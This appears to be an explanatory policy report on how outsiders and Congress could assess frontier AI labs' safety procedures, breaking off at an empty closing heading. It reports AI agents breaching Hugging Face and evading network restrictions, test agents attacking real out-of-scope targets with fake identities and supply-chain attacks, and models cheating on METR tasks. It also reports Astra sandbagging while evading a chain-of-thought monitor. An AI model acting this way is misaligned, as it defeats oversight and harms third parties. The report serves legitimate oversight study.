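# Whether outsiders can assess frontier AI labs' internal safety procedures, and how Congress could oversee them

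## What a lab's safety procedures are and what checking them would mean

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each lab follows its own procedures to decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further, to use inside the company and to release to customers. The central document in those procedures is the safety framework, which sets out when a model's capabilities count as dangerous and what staff must then do. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks for their own AI laws.

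The companies write these rules, apply them and do most of the reporting on the results. The question of whether outsiders can check any of this became pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a wave of similar admissions followed.

### From threshold to release

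OpenAI's procedure is the easier one to follow step by step, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names the documents that staff write and the people who receive them. (OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported, so details may shift.)

A lab's safety procedures start with thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI defines a High and a Critical level in each of three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified what Critical safeguards are. The levels concern risks of "severe harm", which means death or grave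 injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Staff then run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. They start with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, equipped with the best available software tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. If doubt remains, the company can order "deep dives" such as laboratory studies, outside testing or red-teaming (attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour). The determination of whether the model has reached a threshold rests on "holistic judgment" as well as the scores.

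For each way the model could cause severe harm, staff then choose safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and the level of performance that counts as good enough. They describe these in a Safeguards Report, along with their estimate of the remaining risk. That report and the Capabilities Report, which contains the test results, go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The panel makes recommendations, but the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes the decision and can do so without the panel's recommendation. OpenAI states explicitly that the panel cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

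Anthropic reaches a similar result through a different process. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's public models and some internal ones. Colleagues criticise the draft. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final determination and afterwards inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say over the board's membership. However, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

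The last step is publication. With a new model the lab issues a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

The public sees the framework, which is on the company's website, and the system card, which comes out with the model. Most of what happens in between is recorded only internally, in the full reports, the advisory panel's reasoning, the raw test logs and the objections that staff wrote down. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it does publish. Anthropic gives the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and discloses the existence of each redaction in the public version. An outside checker would probably first want to see OpenAI's written justification for considering a model's risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, commits the company to recording that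 justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

Outsiders have less evidence about internal use, meaning a lab's own use of a model before or without a public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and places containment, alignment testing and monitoring before any customer uses the model. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", but an agent used only by its own engineers may not count. Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses certain kinds of risks that are significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. Outsiders cannot tell when the 30 days start, because Anthropic makes that determination internally.

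### Design, compliance and effectiveness

Checking a lab's safety procedures could mean asking whether they are adequate on paper (design), whether the lab follows them (compliance), or whether they prevent harm (effectiveness). A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

Design is the easiest part for an outsider to check, because doing so mostly takes the text of the procedures and some knowledge of the field. OpenAI measures its High biology threshold against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures one of its thresholds against the best AI models of 2023. A biosecurity expert can dispute either baseline without access to the lab. A reader can also see that the people who decide on a release run the company that profits from it, and can see how much a lab has promised. Anthropic, for example, separates its own plans from its more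 demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

A policy's text can't show whether a company complied with it, because compliance depends on what people did. Anthropic (2026) gives a small example on the web page where it logs changes to its policy. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. An outsider would have struggled to discover either problem. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, but it also means that a company can restore compliance by loosening its policy, and someone who checked only compliance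 would record an improvement. Vague wording has a similar effect, because a rule that calls for holistic judgment is hard to violate.

Judging whether safeguards work requires evidence from attempts to defeat them and from what happens in use. OpenAI lists some possible measures, including how much effort red-teamers need to break a safeguard, how reliably monitoring catches a harmful request, and how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards). Because the harms in question are rare, a year without a biological attack is equally consistent with excellent safeguards and with nobody having tried. Failures are more informative, and the Hugging Face breach was better evidence about OpenAI's containment of its agents than any passage in a framework could be.

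An evaluation tests a model, while an audit examines an organisation's records, staff and systems against a stated standard and ends in a signed report. A lab could skip half of its own procedure and still pass an outside evaluation if the model happened to be harmless. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the labs, therefore proposes auditing the whole organisation, and it grades audits by the level of assurance they provide. Anthropic commissions something narrower, a roughly yearly third-party review of whether it kept to its main procedural commitments. Under its policy, the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass even if a threshold were in the wrong place.

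A safety case would bring the three questions together. It is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, which a critic can challenge step by step. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says labs should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and has so far published a set of early guidelines.

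### Levels of access

AI auditing researchers usually classify access by how much of the model a tester can reach. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (the tester sees only the model's outputs), grey-box access (some internal information) and white-box access (the full system). It adds "outside-the-box" access to the surrounding code, documentation, training data and internal evaluation findings. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) includes an intermediate form in which testers can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters, which addresses labs' fear of theft.

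Papers disagree somewhat about how useful black-box access, the weakest form of access, is to an auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor should have, since it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* treats it as very limiting. Both can be true, but checking a company's procedures also involves the people at the company, and neither view covers them.

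A scale that includes them has six levels:

- **Published text:** frameworks, system cards and public risk reports.
- **The released model:** what any paying customer can use.
- **The model without its safeguards:** a version that does not refuse dangerous requests.
- **Internal documents and logs:** the reports, test records and decisions behind the published summary.
- **Interviews with staff:** conversations with the people who ran the tests or argued about them.
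- **Continuing presence:** an outsider who works inside the company over months.

Outsiders' access differs in kind as well as in degree. A government testing institute may have access to the model without safeguards but to none of the lab's documents, while an investigator backed by a court may have many documents but no access to the model.

Access at the same named level can also vary a lot. "Interviews", for example, can mean a free conversation or a list of approved names. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to embed their staff as assessors. According to ITPro, the assessors get extensive material, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from the middle of training. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx,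 founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a further condition for one of the four organisations, Apollo Research. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest.

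### One claim at six levels

If a lab announces that a model does not cross its biological-weapons threshold, outsiders first need to know which threshold it means. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower one, roughly for help that lets people with basic training make known weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. A model can cross the lower threshold without crossing the higher one.

A model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a new agent without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise have needed. "Well-funded" means something like millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the weapon must be capable of consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Testing this directly would mean building the weapon, so the lab tests proxies, such as whether the model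 can solve separate parts of the design problem, and infers from the results whether the model crosses the threshold.

| Access | What an outsider could confirm | What an outsider could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | The lab defines the threshold and reports tests that bear on it | The claim as worded, if the published results contradict it |
| Released model | Very little; a refusal is evidence of a safeguard, not of inability | The claim, if a tester obtains specialist-level design help from the ordinary product |
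| Model without safeguards | The lab's scores replicate, and skilled testers get no more out of the model | The claim, if better prompting or tools lift the model well past what the lab reported |
| Internal documents and logs | Staff fixed the cut-off before they saw results and tested the version that the lab released | The claim that testing was adequate, if logs show skipped tests or overruled experts |
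| Interviews with staff | The people who ran the tests share the official conclusion | The completeness of the record, if staff describe tests or objections that nobody wrote down |
| Continuing presence | The lab repeats the tests when the model or its tools change | The claim's currency, if an update raises the model's abilities and nobody retests |

Refuting a claim is easier than confirming it at nearly every level. One convincing demonstration of a capability refutes the claim that a model lacks it, whereas a failed attempt may only mean that the tester was not good enough. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because tools and techniques keep improving after the test.

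A more serious version of the same problem is that a model may perform worse when it is being tested. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and proposes either to find methods that overcome it or to assume a cautious upper bound. The possibility of sandbagging conflicts with the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice. Testers would need the model's internals or its training history to have much chance of detecting sandbagging, and it's unclear how good that chance would be even then.

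Even with all six levels, a reviewer must still judge whether a proxy result means that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not prove it has. Two careful reviewers with complete access could read the same file and disagree, though access would ensure that they had the right file.

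Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who read a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish their criticism. The company must bring them in only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the separate threshold for automating AI research, so the biological claim alone would not require a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one.

### Where Congress comes in

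Congress passes laws, investigates through its committees, and decides how much money federal agencies get, but it does not inspect companies itself. A committee can call executives to a hearing. It can also issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents, to get internal records and staff testimony that voluntary arrangements often don't provide. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and were due to take over that power on 3 January 2027. But committee staff are largely lawyers and policy specialists, who can't strip the safeguards from a model and measure what information it can provide about pathogens. Congress depends on others for that work, either an agency it funds, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, or outside assessors whose access it could require by law.

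## What labs assess and publish themselves

Most of what Congress and the public know about the dangers of a frontier model comes from the company that built it. If the company finds that its model exceeds a risk threshold, it has to delay the model or pay for more safeguards, and usually both. It could also decide that the test was poor or the threshold too low, and change either. Sometimes that will be justified, because tests of AI models become outdated within months and the early thresholds were written for models that did not exist yet. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company made the change to fix a real flaw or to avoid the delay and expense.

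### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is unusually easy to follow because the company published something at almost every step. The relevant rule in its framework is that OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified Critical safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from one broad instruction. When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it expected to update it again before any model reached the Critical level.

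On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after a few days of internal testing, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its model Astra. It paused only the internal activities that fell short of new security requirements, and it began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent (an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running code). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown, and quoted a White House official who called OpenAI's notice to the administration voluntary.

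Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements, but many other workloads stayed paused. Most of the framework OpenAI was rewriting dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

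It's hard to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule here. On a strict reading, "halt further development" covers all development, and some continued. OpenAI could answer that the rule applies only once a model has reached the level, and nobody had yet determined that one had. It could also answer that its August security requirements were the specification the rule calls for. Both answers are reasonable. But the framework has a written standard for High safeguards and none for Critical ones, so an outsider has nothing to compare the August requirements with.

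In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the big training run on 28 August. The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The first customers got access 27 days after OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement.

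The evidence that Astra had reached the level was strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which company experts gave the model the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to break in, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked the model to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI also openly reported a weaker result. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but in one task it failed to use the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. Staff therefore built a new set of tasks from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

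OpenAI applied the stricter label even though an outside tester saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, a result the company could have used to justify not applying it.

OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, staff gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted targets that the models were not supposed to attack. Sol went after the planted targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, and OpenAI has further layers of protection beyond the model itself. But outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% is enough, because OpenAI never committed to a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, argues that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment"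 because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. The card only summarises the Safeguards Report that OpenAI's leadership based its decision on.

### Replacing the tests

OpenAI changed several of its tests for Astra. In biology, it had used three tests as proxies for the Critical level. It retired two of them and added three new ones, but reported results for the retired tests one last time.

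| What the model has to do | Cut-off | Astra's best score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 | Kept |
| Predict how mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 | New |
| Predict which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | New |
| Predict how a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | New |
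| Pick out the protein that binds to a target | 30% | 0% | Retired |
| Design DNA that binds to given proteins | 90% | 11.27% | Retired |

An outsider can tell from the card that the change of tests did not affect the result this time, because Astra missed every cut-off. OpenAI's reasons for retiring the two tests are also convincing. In the protein-binding test, some versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that exactly one of the five candidates was correct. The DNA test compared the model's designs with another program's predictions rather than laboratory results.

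The new cut-offs are less well supported. OpenAI says all three were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, with some experimental data for one of them. It expects to change both its methods and the thresholds as it learns more. If the next model scored 0.65 on the human-protein test, OpenAI would have to decide whether the model had become dangerous or the cut-off had been too low, while a finished product waited for release.

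Something similar has already happened at the lower level, High. Astra exceeded the cut-off on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI may retire two of those three because models now score too well on them. As a precaution, OpenAI still treats Astra as High. A high score can mean that a test is no longer informative, but a dangerous model would also score high.

Staff also tested whether they would notice if Astra deliberately underperformed. When they told the model to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) caught less than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. Astra was following instructions in these tests, and OpenAI has not shown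 that it would underperform without being told to. But the company concludes that if the model did try, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". That makes every reassuring score in the table less trustworthy, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it.

System cards also change after release. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card's section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch-day summary, includes the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol but not the limitation that now follows it in the card. OpenAI logged the revision openly, but most customers and journalists will have formed their view from the first version.

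### Anthropic's cards and its rewritten policy

Anthropic's assessments depend more on comparison with its earlier models. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the finding that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model already on general release. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This approach saves work and its conclusion may well be correct, but that conclusion relies on the assessment of Fable 5, which a reader has to look up in a different document. Anthropic published its next card in the Opus line, for Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. Readers of any card in such a series should check which conclusions come from new tests and which the company has carried over.

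A lab can also make the right decision through a poor process, so a run of releases without disaster would not show that its process is sound. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the company's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get Opus 5 right.

The rules changed too. Anthropic had once pledged to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to keep them safe, as Axios recalled when OpenAI slowed Astra. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

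Anyone who compared the old and new texts could see that a firm condition now depended on what rivals did, and that Anthropic had added material such as the regular Risk Reports. Anthropic also publicly argued that if one careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. That argument is serious, but Anthropic could have raised it just as easily in 2023, when it made the pledge.

Readers could not tell from the texts why Anthropic made the change when it did. Its staff may have expected an upcoming model to trigger the old pledge, in which case the rewrite spared the company a pause, or the company may have dropped the pledge when no model was close to triggering it. Only the internal forecasts and test results from that winter would show which was true. Readers also couldn't tell whether Anthropic had a lead or how it would measure one.

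By August, OpenAI had paused some of its training, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models required no pause if staff followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders could read the safeguards, but they largely had to take Anthropic's word that staff were following them.

Comparing texts works best on smaller edits. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover a model that could significantly help an attacker. It now covers only a model that could replace scarce, world-leading specialists. A model that made a competent team much faster would have met the old threshold but might not meet the new one. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy and a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. "Revision" is the accurate word, as readers can tell from those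 two documents alone.

OpenAI's framework also depends on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 update, the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". To loosen its rules this way, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. But if both companies may loosen their rules because of what the other does, an outsider can't tell what either has promised from its framework alone.

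### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's published safety framework calls for safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting harmfully) before models at that level are used internally on a large scale. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

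OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interprets the safeguards as necessary only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company accepted that its wording was ambiguous.

The framework's text partly supports both readings. In the column that lists the safeguards, the requirement has no condition. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk. The Midas Project's reading fits the list of safeguards better, but OpenAI's better explains why the requirement exists. Outsiders can learn this much from the public document. To learn more, they would need the autonomy tests themselves, which measured proxies for autonomy, and some record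 of how staff understood the rule before the release depended on it.

A future complaint of this kind may be weaker because OpenAI could argue that the law does not enforce some of the promises in its Preparedness Framework. In its May 2026 announcement of the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

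### Public scorecards

Several groups grade the labs by systematically reviewing their documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The institute's staff collect evidence on each company, mostly from public sources and partly from a voluntary questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then grades the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

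Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has the narrower aim of measuring openness. Researchers use 100 indicators to check whether a company discloses facts about, for example, its training data, computing power, risk tests and users. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also revised the indicators. IBM scored highest, with 95, but it does not train the most capable models. The index isn't designed to measure how dangerous a model is or how well anyone has secured it.

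A third approach is to check whether companies keep their promises. A 2025 study scored the public behaviour of 16 companies against the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

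Those zeros show why scorecards measure disclosure better than practice. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with no security. A lab can also raise its grade with a well-written policy that staff ignore. Questionnaires help only a little, since the company fills them in.

The scorecards are still useful for comparing labs. If one lab publishes its test results and another doesn't, a legislator can ask the second to explain why. But a grade such as a C+ is weak evidence about what happens inside a lab.

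### How far the case for self-assessment goes

Labs know their models better than anyone else, and they can test them in ways that outsiders usually can't. OpenAI's red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal rules of its safeguards while searching for jailbreaks. In one measured part of that work, just running the model under attack took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. A lab can also act on its results immediately, faster than any regulator would. OpenAI introduced new restrictions within days of its first worrying results on Astra.

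Self-assessment has also led OpenAI to make decisions that cost it money, most clearly with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. In November OpenAI said it was holding the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. The company also stopped training and testing its strongest models after a research model got around its network restrictions in September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, puts the pause at 11 days. OpenAI would be unlikely to do these things if it treated its safety procedures as pure publicity.

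Such decisions are weaker evidence about the procedure as a whole, however. Outsiders hear that a lab has held back a model if the lab announces it or someone tells a reporter, but nobody can count the cases in which staff raised concerns and the release went ahead. The GPT-6.1 decision is also harder to examine than a release would have been. Labs publish system cards when they release models, so the public has no comparable account of which tests the model failed, how badly, or whether OpenAI's engineers continued to use it. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so the decision shows that the company will give up an upgrade because of its own tests. It might behave differently if a rival had just overtaken it and it had nothing else to sell.

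A company can also misjudge which of its activities need monitoring, despite its expertise and access. Before the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous, which were frontier training runs and the internal use of its best models. OpenAI acknowledged in August that this left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. No outsider had been in a position to question that choice. OpenAI widened the monitoring after the breach.

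Much also depends on whether a lab's assessors have any independence, and outsiders often lack even basic facts about this. In August the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An organisation chart and a few interviews would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI is not obliged to give the public either.

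## Testing the models from outside

Outside testers can run a model instead of relying on the lab's description of it. The three most important are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of the British government; its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); and METR, a nonprofit research group known for measuring the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own. Labs also invite private specialists, including Apollo Research for deception, SecureBio for biological risks and Irregular for hacking.

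### From agreement to publication

Outsiders need a lab's consent to test an unreleased model. METR (2026) reported in June that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. UK AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, and also lists agreements with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and Microsoft from May 2026. In April 2024, UK AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year, they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment.

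The White House executive order of early June 2026 provides for a review of models before release, but that review is also voluntary. The main exception is open-weight models, which outsiders can test without the developer's agreement because anyone can download them. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed one of these, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

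The lab then chooses what to give each tester. METR received the final version of Sol, a "railfree" version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and the model's raw chain of thought. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra but couldn't compare Astra's reasoning with Sol's, because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought, which METR had received.

Testers usually want a model's safeguards turned off. UK AISI has labs disable their cyber classifiers, which are the filters that block hacking requests. SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities without OpenAI's production filters. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer can do with the model.

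Outside testers often have little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could read its chain of thought on two of them. UK AISI did not complete some of its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra's behaviour, and said that limited time had made its analysis less thorough. In a hacking test that UK AISI published in December, a typical successful run by Astra took over 42 hours. Testers can run many copies at once, but three days is hardly enough to study a run that long, fix a mistake in the set-up and try again.

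OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before it was published. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to regard the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An earlier METR evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was done under the same terms.

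UK AISI's findings on Astra first appeared in OpenAI's system card on 3 September, the day the rollout began. AISI published its own post on 28 September. The card's sections on capabilities and alignment also include results from three private testers but none from CAISI, the American government's tester. CAISI may well have tested the model, but a member of Congress could not learn from those sections what it found.

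None of these arrangements obliges a lab to act on a bad result, and the lab still decides whether to release a model with known weaknesses. UK AISI can find weaknesses and press a lab to fix them, which seems to help. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

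### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR gives models over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the success rates to calculate a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model would complete half the time. The model may be much faster.

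Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The test result depends almost entirely on how METR scores the attempts in which Sol cheated.

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
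| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding loopholes, a skill that METR did not set out to measure, though that skill is itself a concern. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

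METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

METR's measurements have become less precise as the models have improved. Its earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with eight times for Sol even under the standard method. Other testers also have trouble with cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

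### Out-of-scope attacks in UK AISI's tests

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. In each run, the model had to break into the network and find a piece of protected data. AISI left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and it had the hacking filters switched off.

In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of actual harm.

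By these numbers, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and Sol in one of 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also misconfigured some of the instructions, which made the task look impossible within the rules. OpenAI adds that the instructions named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

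Outside testers can evidently make the same containment mistakes as the labs they check. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models attacked real targets when they had internet access and the filters were off. He is probably right in hindsight, but AISI, which specialises in this kind of testing, had not expected behaviour this extensive or severe. Its monitoring did not detect the behaviour until 28 July, three days after it began, although staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

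UK AISI then built a safer version of the situation, using other AI models to simulate the internet so that no real systems could be reached. It gave models a difficult hacking task in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that the target depends on. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

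OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra in what appears to be the same evaluation: 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures may come from different rounds of testing or different ways of counting, but neither source explains the gap. The card also reports that the number fell to 2 of 500 when AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. Clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, but people who give tasks to AI agents often don't spell out every restriction.

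### Recognising a test

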